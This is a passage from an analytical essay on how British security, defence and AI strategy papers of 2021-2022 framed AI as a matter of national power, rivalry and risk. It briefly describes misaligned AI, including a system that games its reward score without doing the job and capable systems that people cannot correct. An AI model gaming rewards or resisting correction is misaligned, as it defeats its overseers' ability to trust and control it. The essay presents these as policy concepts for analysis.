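# Advanced AI in UK Security and Defence Strategy Documents, 2021–2022

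## What the documents are and how to read them

In 2021 and 2022 the British government published several papers on security and defence that treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power. The two main ones are the Integrated Review of March 2021, which covered foreign and security policy as a whole, and the Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, in which the Ministry of Defence (MOD) planned how the armed forces would adopt AI. A civilian paper, the National AI Strategy, came between them. The papers' passages on AI are mostly about research, industry and military advantage, though a few are about accidents or AI that people cannot control. In 2023 the government made the safety of the most capable AI models a priority, and the earlier papers' role in that change is debatable.

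### Reviews, command papers and departmental strategies

A strategic review is a government's statement of what threatens the country, what it wants in the world and what means it will use. The last full British review before 2021 dated from 2015. John Bew, the foreign policy adviser at 10 Downing Street, led the 2021 review with officials from across Whitehall, according to *The Integrated Review* (2021), a briefing by the consultancy GK Strategy. The review was broad enough to include the official statement of nuclear weapons policy, as the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *The Integrated Review and Disarmament* (2021) pointed out.

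The UK Government's review, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), took more than a year to draft. According to an annex, officials received more than 450 submissions from the public and held over 100 meetings with foreign partners. They also used "red teams", groups that attack a draft from an ally's or an adversary's point of view. A sentence that remains after this process is usually one that many departments could accept, so a single striking phrase may be weak evidence of what ministers cared about.

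"Command paper" describes how a document reaches Parliament. The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper* explains that a minister lays the paper, nominally by command of the Sovereign, and that the category includes major strategies, treaties and draft bills. The Prime Minister presented the Integrated Review as CP 403, according to the title page of the printed edition (2021). Under the standing order in UK Parliament's *Presentation of command papers*, delivering a paper to an office of the House of Commons counts as presenting it. Presentation involves no vote and does not make a strategy law. The Defence Command Paper, the MOD's more detailed plan from the same month, gets its everyday name from this format.

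A departmental strategy, such as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), is narrower. In it, one ministry sets out what it plans to do with its own people and budget. Its ministers approve the text, usually after other departments have had a chance to object.

The Treasury sets departments' budgets for one or more years in Spending Reviews, and Parliament then votes the funds. None of these papers allocates money. Ministers called the Integrated Review a "guide for action" that would "inform" later Spending Reviews. According to the government's summary, the review's objectives, which run to 2025, apply to every department. The 2021 review's funding annex lists decisions already made in the Spending Review of November 2020, four months earlier, including a rise of over £24 billion in cash terms for defence over four years. At least £6.6 billion of the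 defence settlement was for research and development, including research into AI, but the annex gives no figure for AI alone.

The government therefore holds departments to a strategy mostly through administrative means. The National Security Council, the committee where senior ministers settle security policy, oversees the work. Departments write delivery plans, and ministers receive regular reports on progress against them. A promise that isn't in a delivery plan can lapse without anyone formally dropping it.

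### The dates, and what AI could do

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | The Treasury's Spending Review sets the MOD's budget for four years |
| 16 March 2021 | The government publishes the Integrated Review |
| 22 March 2021 | The MOD publishes the Defence Command Paper, *Defence in a Competitive Age* |
| 22 September 2021 | The government publishes the National AI Strategy |
| 15 June 2022 | The MOD publishes the Defence AI Strategy and a companion policy on ethics, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* |
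| 30 November 2022 | The American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | The government's taskforce on advanced AI begins |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The government hosts an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park |

The taskforce's date comes from the OECD's (2026) directory of national AI policies. The directory also traces the AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in the month of the summit, directly to that taskforce.

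Every strategy in the table predates ChatGPT and can't fairly be faulted for not foreseeing it, but there was already considerable evidence of what AI could do. In mid-2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. It could write a passable short article and pick up a new task from a few examples, though it also invented facts and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. In August 2020 a program beat an experienced American fighter pilot five rounds to nil in a simulated dogfight, though the program had perfect information about its opponent's position. Later that year DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, showed that its AlphaFold system could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them.

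The Defence AI Strategy, published in June 2022, followed further advances. By then AI systems were suggesting working code to programmers and producing pictures from written descriptions. The month before, DeepMind had described Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, in many cases well below the level of an expert. People who followed the field could see signs of generality, but few ministers had used such a system. Arguments about the long-term danger of AI predated these systems. The Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had published well-known books on the subject in 2014 and 2020.

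### Terms, and four dangers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as finding vehicles in satellite photographs. Misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. For example, a system rewarded for a high score may find a way to raise the score without doing the job. The National AI Strategy calls this "non-aligned" AI.

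An extreme risk is a risk of very large harm at national or global scale, usually with a low or unknown probability. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The destruction of one city would be extreme but not existential. Usage varies in borderline cases. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) defines existential threats as dangers of human origin that could cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation. A collapse from which people later recovered would fit that definition but not the stricter one above.

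"AI risk" in a government paper can refer to at least four dangers. The first is falling behind rivals, where another state builds or adopts AI sooner and gains wealth, influence or military power from it. The second is hostile use, where a state, criminal or terrorist uses AI for cyberattacks, propaganda or weapons. The third is accidents and escalation, where a country's own system fails, or automated systems on two sides react to each other so fast that a crisis grows before anyone can stop it. The fourth is loss of control over the AI itself, where a capable and misaligned system acts in ways that people cannot correct.

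Distinguishing the danger of falling behind from the danger of accidents matters because their remedies conflict. A government that fears falling behind will want to deploy sooner, while one that fears accidents will want to test for longer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that borrows from nuclear strategy, and describes a 2022 model of a technology race in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems faster. No one has measured this effect in British procurement, but the model shows how a remedy for one danger can worsen another.

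The words "safety" and "security" partly match the division. The Center for AI Policy, an American campaign group, observed in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that English speakers use "safety" when something may be faulty, as in aviation, and "security" when they fear an attacker. In that sense, hostile use is a security problem and accidents are a safety problem. Loss of control is harder to place because it begins as a design fault, but a system capable enough to resist correction would in some ways resemble an opponent.

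### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitisation theory, in international relations, is an account of what happens when governments use security language. In the 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Ole Wæver observed that some utterances perform an act, such as making a promise or naming a ship, and argued that "security" works the same way. In his view, an official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built the idea into a general method in *Security* (1998).

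In their scheme, a securitising move is the claim that something of value, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival that justifies measures outside the ordinary rules. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, a later article on the theory, describes two stages. An actor argues that an existential threat is urgent and must come first, and the move then succeeds only if a "significant audience" accepts the argument. The audience is essential because the actor is asking for release from rules that others could enforce. The audience's role is also why the theory treats security as a social fact. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) make the point strongly. On this view, an issue becomes a security threat because an audience accepts the claim, whether or not the danger objectively exists.

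A British strategy paper is written partly for the Treasury, which can refuse money, and Parliament, which can refuse powers. The Integrated Review also addressed officials who had never thought of their departments as part of national security, but whose cooperation the plan needed.

Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, found the 1998 book inconsistent about what counts as success. In one place it includes emergency action in the definition, and in another it requires only that someone argue that there is an existential threat. She proposed a different test that does not depend on the audience. Someone must identify a threat that justifies a response, that person or someone acting on their instructions must then change what they do, and the actor must justify the change by pointing to the same threat. This test suits strategy papers well because it requires the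 reader to check what was done as well as what was written. It is also demanding, since money that a department secured before it described the threat is poor evidence that the description changed anyone's behaviour.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde saw security as a failure of ordinary politics, and preferred in the long run to move issues back into normal debate. One reason, Wæver argues in his chapter, is that rulers decide what counts as a threat, so they can use the label to protect themselves, as the communist governments of Eastern Europe did when they treated calls for change as threats to the state. His main example of an issue that does not suit security treatment is the environment, because pollution is mostly unintended, whereas security thinking has traditionally concerned one side trying to impose its will on another. He adds that security language favours centralised state action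 and, by sorting the world into "us" and "them", draws attention away from harm that a country does itself.

Security language is well suited to describing the risks of falling behind and of hostile use, because both involve a rival or an attacker. It is much less suited to accidents caused by a faulty AI system in a country's own arsenal, which, like pollution, involve no adversary.

Governments can treat a danger as serious without declaring an emergency. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes the language of threat, which names an adversary and calls for exceptional measures, from the language of risk, which describes causes of possible harm and calls for precaution and safety margins. Ordinary politics instead weighs one good against another. The study covered 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press.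 It found both threat and risk language in official documents, though White House texts leaned towards risk, and concluded that managing risk allows more durable and cooperative policy than naming enemies. Its evidence is American, but the distinction also applies to Britain, where a risk register and a plan for military advantage may both be classed as national security.

### Two readings, and how to test them

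On one reading, treating AI as a security issue made it easier for the government to turn to AI safety in 2023. It brought AI to the attention of prime ministers and the National Security Council, and it put specialists in post. Buzan, quoted by Wæver, conceded that the security label is very good at mobilising people and setting priorities. If this reading is right, the people who built the 2023 taskforce and institute should have drawn on earlier commitments, staff or budgets, and there should be evidence of work on loss of control from before ChatGPT appeared.

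On the rival reading, the same framing drew attention toward capability and advantage and away from dangers that all countries share. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay attacking Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 call for the United States to win a race to superintelligence, summarises the fullest case for this reading. It relies on a 2023 study by Nathan Sears of ten attempts to present a danger as a threat to all humanity, on issues from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. Sears found that such attempts tended to fail when great powers treated the issue as one of national survival, because each then sought supremacy where mutual restraint was needed. He also found partial successes, including the ozone hole and biological weapons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the related argument that once US policymakers equate a lead in AI with national security, almost any regulation starts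 to look like a danger to the nation.

If the diversion reading is right for Britain, we should find that money and named officials were assigned to adopting AI but not to the extreme risks the documents mention. We should also find that ministers had to build new bodies in 2023 because the existing ones had done little. Better evidence would be a warning about extreme risk that someone raised and others set aside in favour of speed. Silence about extreme risk would not be enough, since officials may simply have thought the danger remote.

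Both readings could also be wrong, because ChatGPT and the public alarm that followed might have caused the 2023 turn whatever the earlier papers contained. Timing alone cannot show which explanation is right, since the strategies all came before ChatGPT and almost all of the turn came after it.

The same questions therefore apply to each document. Which of the four dangers does it describe, and who or what does it name as the source? Does it place the danger within the next budget, in the 2030s, or at no stated time? Did any commitment that followed have an owner, money and a deadline? A promise to "monitor" a risk may have an owner but no date by which anyone must report.

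The government ranks serious risks by likelihood and impact in the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. A risk missing from the public documents may therefore have been included in the classified assessment.

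## The Integrated Review of 2021: AI as a measure of national power

The Integrated Review uses the term AI fewer than thirty times in more than ninety printed pages, and about half of those uses are in a single case study. By comparison, in *The Integrated Review – Policy Exchange's Reflections*, the London think tank Policy Exchange (2021) counted over 70 mentions of space in the review. The passages on AI are still worth close reading because they are part of a larger argument that a state's command of technology increasingly determines its power.

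### Technology as a "metric of power"

Prime Minister Boris Johnson's vision for 2030, set out near the start of the Integrated Review, was for Britain to be known as a "Science and Tech Superpower". It would still rank at least third in the world on "relevant performance measures" for research and innovation, and it would have a "leading edge" in critical areas such as AI. The Review does not name the measures. It also lists Britain as fourth in the Global Innovation Index, so success would depend on which ranking ministers chose. The AI target has no measure, and its starting point is unclear. The government claimed in the AI case study that Britain already had "an early lead", but in the section on global trends it described unnamed technology "superpowers" as the countries with a lead to defend.

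The Integrated Review bases its vision on an official assessment of the world to 2030, which identified four trends: power would shift towards the Indo-Pacific, above all towards China; systemic competition would intensify; technology would change rapidly; and transnational challenges such as climate change, disease and terrorism would test every country.

The government used the term "systemic competition" to mean rivalry between states, and between democratic and authoritarian systems of government. This rivalry would extend beyond armies and territory to political models, international rules, trade, technology, cyberspace and space. Much of it would happen short of open war, through cyber attacks, disinformation and economic pressure. The government described China as a systemic competitor and Russia as the most acute direct threat.

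The section on technology is headed "science and technology as a metric of power". The Integrated Review argues that a state that can develop and exploit new technology gains economic, political and military advantages. Other states know this and are investing, so this ability is becoming a more important measure of a state's standing. To keep an edge, it says, a country needs either a lead in the technology or dependable access to it, along with skilled people, natural resources, data and protection for its intellectual property. The section mentions AI only once, as a tool that speeds up scientific discovery. The government's view of AI as a measure of power therefore has to be inferred from what it wrote about technology in general, but the inference is safe because AI comes first in its list of priority technologies.

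The remedy the Integrated Review proposed for a subject depended partly on which of the four trends it was placed under. For transnational challenges, the Review called for collective action through international bodies. It described technology as a source of both cooperation and competition, but most of the detail is about competition. It also used the language of existential risk for climate change and biodiversity loss, describing them as long-term challenges that could "threaten the future of humanity", but said nothing comparable about AI.

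The AI case study is the longest passage on the subject, at under 200 words. It attributes Britain's lead in AI to home-grown research, start-ups and a history of innovation in computing. The government handled AI policy through the Office for AI, a government unit, and the AI Council, a committee of outside experts. A partnership between government, industry and universities, worth nearly £1 billion, was funding fellowships, research and the "effective and ethical" adoption of AI. It was also looking for chances to work with other countries on research, ethics and regulation. The defence and security sectors were also investing more in autonomy, cyber security, logistics and intelligence.

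The case study ends with a promise to review the country's AI needs for the next decade, so that Britain "stays ahead" of international competition. The government set no deadline and did not say who would be responsible, though the National AI Strategy followed six months later. A shorter passage elsewhere committed the government to a Defence AI Strategy and a new centre to speed up the armed forces' adoption of AI.

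AI appears again in the chapter on shaping the international order. The UK Government expected states to compete over the rules for what it called "future frontiers", such as cyberspace, space, emerging technology and data. It planned to help write industry-led technical standards, develop regulation, and negotiate with other states over responsible behaviour. It also promised to build transparency and accountability into new technologies from the outset, and to host a Future Tech Forum where governments, companies and academics could discuss common principles. The government believed all this depended on first having a competitive edge, including more influence in AI. It seems to have reasoned that a country with leading companies and laboratories has more say in the standards that others write.

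Some of this work began quickly. In *Global Britain in a divided world*, Niblett (2022) assessed the Review's first year for Chatham House, the foreign policy institute. In April 2021, under the British presidency, the digital ministers of the G7 group of large democracies agreed a framework for cooperating on technical standards. Australia and South Korea joined them in supporting industry-led standards, which Niblett contrasts with Chinese and Russian efforts to put governments in charge. The cooperation was among allies, and part of its purpose was to help them compete with other countries.

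### How own-collaborate-access works

Britain could not lead in every technology, so the UK Government set out a method for choosing, which it called the own-collaborate-access framework. Under it, new teams of officials look ahead for technologies that may matter, assess them, and then decide which deserve priority. They use two pairs of tests, one on benefit and one on Britain's position. A technology meets the first if its social and economic gains would be especially large or if progress in it would help with a pressing global problem. It meets the second if Britain is capable of leading in it or if relying on suppliers outside the country's alliances would carry unacceptable risk. The wording does not make clear whether a technology has to pass both pairs of tests or only one.

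For each priority, officials then choose among three approaches: own, collaborate or access. Owning a technology means leading its development from discovery to large-scale manufacture and sale. Collaborating means contributing something partners cannot easily get elsewhere, and so earning a share in the result. Accessing a technology means acquiring what others have made, through deals, options and good relationships. The approaches overlap, since even a technology that Britain owns will involve some collaboration and some buying from others.

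The government saw itself mainly as an enabler of companies and universities. To secure ownership of a technology, it would improve funding, regulation and incentives. To collaborate, it would identify partners and create suitable market conditions. To gain access, it might set up schemes to invest in technology companies.

The government named AI as one of three areas for its own-collaborate-access framework, along with quantum technologies and engineering biology, but never stated which approach AI called for. The case study suggests a mixture, since training researchers and supporting start-ups fit ownership, while joint work on ethics and regulation fits collaboration. Britain would have to rely mostly on access for computing hardware, because British firms did not make the advanced chips used to train large models. The case study does not mention computing power, but microprocessors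 appear later in the same chapter among the technologies in which Britain hoped to lead for the sake of its cyber power.

DeepMind shows how hard it is to apply the idea of ownership to AI. Google had bought the London laboratory in 2014, so it is unclear whether Britain owned AlphaFold in the framework's sense. The government acknowledged that inventions sometimes leave the country before British companies can grow large enough to exploit them. Its National Security and Investment Bill, then before Parliament, was to give ministers more power to intervene in foreign takeovers, but it came seven years too late to affect the sale of DeepMind.

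The framework has no test for how dangerous a technology might be. AI could qualify because it is valuable, because Britain is good at it, or because dependence on others would be risky. The chapter treats ethics as one of the conditions for a competitive edge. The government wanted ethical and legal frameworks that would "foster public trust and early adoption". Good rules may well help an industry do this, but a department that treats ethics as a route to early adoption has little to guide it when caution would mean adopting a system later, or not at all.

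### The dangers the government named

Warnings about technology are scattered across several chapters. The UK Government named six main dangers that bear on AI, directly or indirectly.

| Danger | Source | Main response promised |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation online | Hostile states and non-state actors | An online safety law, a media literacy strategy and work with the G7 |
| Surveillance and loss of privacy | Authoritarian governments, and the growing use of personal data | Protection of human rights online |
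| Disruption to the labour market | Automation | Help for people whose jobs disappear |
| Cyber attack | States and organised crime groups | A new cyber strategy in 2021, and more routine use of the National Cyber Force |
| Gaps in global rules | Technology that changes faster than institutions can | Diplomacy over standards, and the Future Tech Forum |
| New routes to weapons of mass destruction | States and terrorists who acquire civilian technology with military uses | Export controls and changes to the international regimes against proliferation |

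The government did not explicitly link any of these dangers to AI. It mentioned AI only as a way to counter disinformation, although GPT-3 had been able to write passable articles since summer 2020. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had published an ethical framework for its use of AI in February 2021, and the uses it envisaged included disrupting foreign disinformation campaigns.

The Integrated Review gives far more space to falling behind rivals than to any of the other three dangers that "AI risk" can refer to. It also covers hostile use of technology well, though only in general terms, and gives some attention to escalation, again without mentioning AI. The government expected "novel military technologies" to make conflict more likely and more intense and to threaten strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers have no strong reason to strike first. It noted that a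 crisis could now escalate in a more complex range of ways, and planned national exercises to practise managing one.

A search of the full text of the Integrated Review finds nothing on accidents involving AI, AI that escapes human control, AGI, or autonomous weapons, although the review includes "autonomy" in its list of growing defence capabilities. The word "accidental" occurs once, in a footnote about leaks from biological laboratories.

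The Review's silence on general AI is only weak evidence that officials neglected it. However, they were willing to make firm public judgements about other rare events. They thought it likely that a terrorist group would carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030, and they called another new pandemic a realistic possibility. The government was also willing to discuss general AI, which appeared in the National AI Strategy that September. The closest the Review comes to addressing it is a general promise to prepare for all kinds of unlikely but catastrophic events.

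### Nuclear weapons and "emerging technologies"

One passage of the Review did lead to headlines about AI. In it, the UK Government repeated its negative security assurance, a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unless that country was in material breach of its obligations. The Government reserved the right to review this promise if it became necessary because of the future threat from weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological weapons, or from "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact".

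This clause would change nothing unless a technology threatened harm on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction and the government reviewed the assurance and decided to alter it. Even then, the government's general policy would confine nuclear use to extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies. The clause makes no difference to Russia or China, because the assurance does not cover states that have nuclear weapons.

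The government gave no examples of emerging technologies, but journalists did. The Daily Telegraph's headline, reproduced in RUSI's *Britain could use nuclear weapons against 'emerging technology' threats* (2021), named cyber and AI. The Guardian's, reproduced in RUSI's *Defence review* (2021), mentioned only cyber attack. *The UK Says It Could Now Use Nuclear Weapons Against Threats*, by the American defence news site The War Zone, reports that the Telegraph's unnamed government source listed cyber, AI, encryption and laser weapons. The War Zone also guessed that the clause referred to cyber and AI, but found it hard to see how all four technologies could justify nuclear retaliation.

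Specialists in nuclear policy were more careful. Sebastian Brixey-Williams, writing in BASIC's *The Nuclear Weapons Dimensions of the 2021 Integrated Review* (2021) on the day the Review was published, thought the government had probably left the wording vague on purpose. He suggested that it might refer to high-precision, long-range conventional missiles or drone swarms. He doubted that the clause made much practical difference, since Britain already reserved the right to revisit the assurance and would have considered new technologies anyway.

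Tom Plant of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, told the broadcaster CNBC that he would not take the clause to cover cyber attacks in isolation. His comments, in RUSI's *Britain changes policy so it can use nuclear weapons*, suggest a broader reading, in which technologies and behaviours might combine in ways that are very hard to predict and one such combination might come to rival weapons of mass destruction.

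People also disagreed about whether policy had changed. The European Leadership Network, a group that works on European security, called the clause "an important shift", and an essay from BASIC treated it as widening the exceptions to the assurance. Officials replying to a letter from anti-nuclear campaigners in April 2021 insisted that the assurances "have not changed" (Trident Ploughshares, *Reply from HM Gov to TP letter about the Integrated Defence Review*, 2021). These statements are compatible because the promise stayed the same while the list of reasons for revisiting it grew.

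The meaning of the clause remained unclear that spring. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, raised the question in the Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy Debate* (2021). Silicon UK's *UK Reserves Nuclear Strike Response For 'Emerging Technologies' Attack* noted that no official had confirmed the newspapers' interpretation that it covered cyber attacks. Pugwash (2021), a scientists' disarmament organisation, believed that British policy ruled out a nuclear response to such attacks.

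The only direct evidence that the clause referred to AI is therefore one anonymous briefing to one newspaper. Plant's reading is more plausible. If he was right, ministers had accepted in print by March 2021 that some technology they could not yet identify might do harm on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. They considered only what this meant for deterrence. A threat of retaliation may restrain a hostile government, but it cannot prevent an accident or correct a misaligned system.

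### Where the ideas came from

Annex B, on evidence and engagement, suggests that a warning about AI could have reached the drafters by several routes. The UK Government invited written submissions from August 2020, met foreign partners, and consulted academics and experts from more than 30 institutions in five discussion sessions. Senior officials also held three roundtables. Two further reviews of expert opinion drew on 45 academics and practitioners. Analysts across government wrote a joint assessment of global trends to 2030, drawing on work about the future by the MOD and the Government Office for Science.

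Besides the red teams, the government set up challenge groups to question the Review's main assumptions. A project on the biases that distort security policy included interviews with ten officials and 17 outside experts.

The questions in the two reviews of expert opinion were broad, however, covering Britain's role in the world over ten years, its capabilities and its systems for using them. Someone who knew about the failures of machine learning might never have had a reason to mention them. According to the annex, the pandemic also restricted consultation.

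Officials catalogued the written submissions and passed them to policy-makers. The annex lists the kinds of organisation that responded, including universities, think tanks and companies, but names none of them, and no passage on AI in the Review cites a submission. RUSI was following military technology at the time, and researchers at Cambridge and Oxford were studying extreme risks from AI. Readers cannot tell from the published text whether advice from any of them influenced what the Review says about AI, or whether officials read a warning about loss of control and set it aside.

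The influence of people on the Review is easier to see than that of documents. John Bew, who led the Review, ran a foreign policy programme at Policy Exchange until he joined Downing Street in 2019. Six days after the Review was published, Policy Exchange listed the many ideas that the Review shared with its own reports. One was net assessment, which measures states' capabilities against each other. Another was an argument from a 2018 report, *A Question of Power*, that Britain should quickly harness emerging technologies, particularly cyber and AI combined with robotics, to gain a strategic advantage.

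The think tank had an incentive to claim credit, and it acknowledged that talk of strategic competition was also spreading through the US National Security Council at the time. Still, the overlap is considerable. The idea that most shaped the passages on AI probably came from people who studied the balance of power between states and would naturally have asked which state was ahead.

### How readers received it

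Policy Exchange saw competition as the Review's central idea and a great improvement on the approach it replaced. It argued that Western governments had relied since the Cold War on lists of risks, which oversimplify the world, encourage a passive and short-term outlook, and neglect underlying causes. A strategy based on threats instead identifies specific rivals and long-term dangers and plans how to deal with them.

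This is close to the distinction between threat and risk that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found in American texts on AI, with the preference reversed. The preference is a drawback for AI because a method that begins with rivals is likely to miss accidents, whereas a list of risks covers how likely an event is and how bad it would be, whoever is to blame. The Review contains both methods. Its chapter on resilience covers "malicious and non-malicious" risks, but the Review discusses AI almost entirely in the chapters about advantage and defence.

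Others welcomed the priority given to technology. The European Leadership Network's *Reflections on the Integrated Review* (2021) praised it as necessary for prosperity and for frustrating hostile states. Steed's *The UK's Integrated Review and the future of cyber* (2021) observed that the government now regarded cyber as a core component of national power and not only as a security problem. AI was thus one of several technologies the government had come to see this way.

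The most detailed criticism of the review's approach to AI came from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer and co-chair of the all-party parliamentary group on AI. His article in PoliticsHome, *Government must resolve AI ethical issues in the Integrated Review*, appeared after the Lords debate in April 2021. He saw a contradiction at the centre of the policy, and asked how the government could reconcile working with other countries on the ethics and regulation of AI with its expectation that countries would compete over rules and standards. The European Commission had just proposed a law that would regulate AI according to risk, and he asked whether Britain would follow.

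Clement-Jones also raised dangers that the government had not addressed. He pointed out that GPT-3 could easily spread disinformation, and asked what the planned online safety law would do about it. He thought digital threats extended far beyond cyber attack, because technologies such as AI can interact and make other hazards more likely. His sharpest complaint was that the MOD had no working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, even though NATO had definitions of "automated" and "autonomous" and Britain had helped to found an international partnership on the responsible use of AI in defence. He hoped that the Defence AI Strategy would settle such questions. He expected it in May 2021, but it was not published until June 2022.

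The United Nations Association's British branch, UNA-UK, raised the same gap in *The UK's Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021). It called on the government to oppose every weapon that can target people autonomously and to work towards a treaty against lethal ones. It warned that without measures to prevent automated killing, Britain would find itself in "an unwinnable arms race".

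In April 2024, three years after the Review, a speaker in a debate on AI in weapon systems recalled its "lofty commitments" to ethical AI and regretted that Britain had still not endorsed limits on autonomous weapons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). The criticism of the delay is fair, but the description of the Review is generous, since its ethical commitments amount to a few phrases about responsible adoption, transparency and collaboration, none of which concerns weapons.

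### Does the language of rivalry raise the risk?

UNA-UK's warning about an arms race is part of a wider objection that talking about AI as a race is itself dangerous. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that such talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes states feel insecure and leaves less room for discussing how to manage AI and share its benefits. If such talk helps to start a real race, the competitors will be tempted to neglect safety, and the risk of conflict will rise. If somebody wins, a very small group may hold most of the power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted governments and researchers to present AI as a common project instead.

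Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that American talk of a race with China to superintelligence went well beyond the evidence that China was racing, and that believing in a race could help cause one.

It is debatable how well the objection fits the Integrated Review. The Review refers to a race to vaccinate people against Covid-19, but never to a race to build AI. Policy Exchange praised it for treating competition as a serious strategic idea and not as a "simplistic sporting-race analogy". A race has a finishing line and one winner, whereas rivals in a long competition can choose where to compete and can cooperate on other matters meanwhile.

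However, the UK Government did write about staying ahead, having a durable competitive edge, and deploying new military technology faster than potential adversaries. It also claimed that adapting quickly could give a "decisive advantage". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument depends on the pressure to hurry, and language like this can create that pressure even without the word "race".

Defenders of the Review can reply that the rivalry was real and that ministers had a duty to plan for it. China had announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a British strategy that ignored this to avoid causing alarm would have been poor. A year after publication, as Niblett observed, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had borne out the Review's warning that Russia was the most acute threat to European security. Britain was also too small a power in AI for its wording to have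 much effect on how fast the United States or China moved.

These are good reasons to plan, but they do not justify any particular way of planning. The invasion confirmed the government's judgement of Russia, but not its approach to AI. Even if the Review's wording had little influence on the Chinese government, it could still have affected British policy, because the government meant the Review to guide departments and later spending. Nobody seems to have measured whether the wording changed what officials did about AI, so the objection is plausible but lacks direct evidence in the British case.

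The government's treatment of other subjects perhaps better shows what it could have done on AI. It called China the biggest state-based threat to Britain's economic security, but planned to work with China on climate change, biodiversity and pandemics. It intended to deter Russia, but also promised to encourage talks among nuclear-armed states to make them less likely to misread each other in a crisis. It evidently believed a country could compete with a rival and still cooperate with it against a shared danger. On AI, it offered to collaborate on research, ethics and regulation without naming any partners, and made no plan to talk to rivals about accidents.

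## The National AI Strategy of 2021: general AI as a security question

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published six months after the Integrated Review, addressed a danger that the Review had left out, misaligned AGI. The Office for AI, a unit shared by the culture and business departments, published the strategy as a civilian paper, and the culture secretary presented it to Parliament as Command Paper 525. It belongs with the security papers because of two short passages, together less than two of its more than sixty pages. In them the government said that it took the risk of misaligned AGI seriously, and promised that the centre of government would work with the security services and departments on both general and narrow AI.

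### A growth plan with a warning in it

Most of the strategy is about prosperity. The government wanted more discoveries made and sold in Britain, the largest possible gain in productivity from AI, and the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance". Its three pillars were investing in people, data, computing power and finance; spreading AI to every region and industry; and governing it. In the foreword, two ministers described Britain as an early leader that had to keep up while other countries "race" to transform their economies. The Integrated Review had never used the word "race" about AI.

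The publicity was about growth too. The UK Government's press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, quotes fifteen people, including the government's chief scientific adviser and the heads of DeepMind and Rolls-Royce, but never mentions AGI or catastrophic risk. In *2021 Statement on the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Nadine Dorries (2021) told the Commons that the challenge was to "fully unlock the power" of AI. She had been culture secretary for one week, so officials had almost certainly settled the strategy's text before she arrived, and her name on the foreword is weak evidence of what she thought about AGI.

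British politicians had mentioned such dangers before, usually to dismiss them or joke about them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, recalls that a Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". In 2019 Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", and no policy immediately followed. Ritchie and colleagues judge that the 2021 strategy's plans for regulation were still mainly about bias, transparency and jobs, with potentially catastrophic risks left to a section at the end. They are right about the regulation, but the government had already raised AGI in the strategy's introduction.

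### The two passages, sentence by sentence

The eleven-sentence passage in the introduction, headed "The longer term", starts with a warning against prediction. The UK Government wrote that since the 1950s, periods of hype about AI had given way to "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, and that the promised results had always stayed about twenty years away. It conceded that AGI may seem like science fiction, but added that concern about safety and "non-human-aligned systems" was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

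In its footnotes to this sentence, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* cites a 2016 magazine article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, and the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, wrote the book and co-wrote the article. The strategy therefore drew on the research literature on misaligned AI, though on a narrow part of it. Russell argues that a machine built to pursue a fixed objective becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable if that objective is wrong.

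The government's "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of existing systems. However, it also took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology evolved, take the possibility of AGI seriously, and "actively direct the technology in a peaceful, human-aligned direction". Directing a technology that private companies were developing, mostly in other countries, would require money, law or diplomacy, and the passage contains no proposals for any of these. Its footnote cites GCHQ's paper on the ethics of AI, which is mainly about how an intelligence agency should use AI and is of little help with steering AGI.

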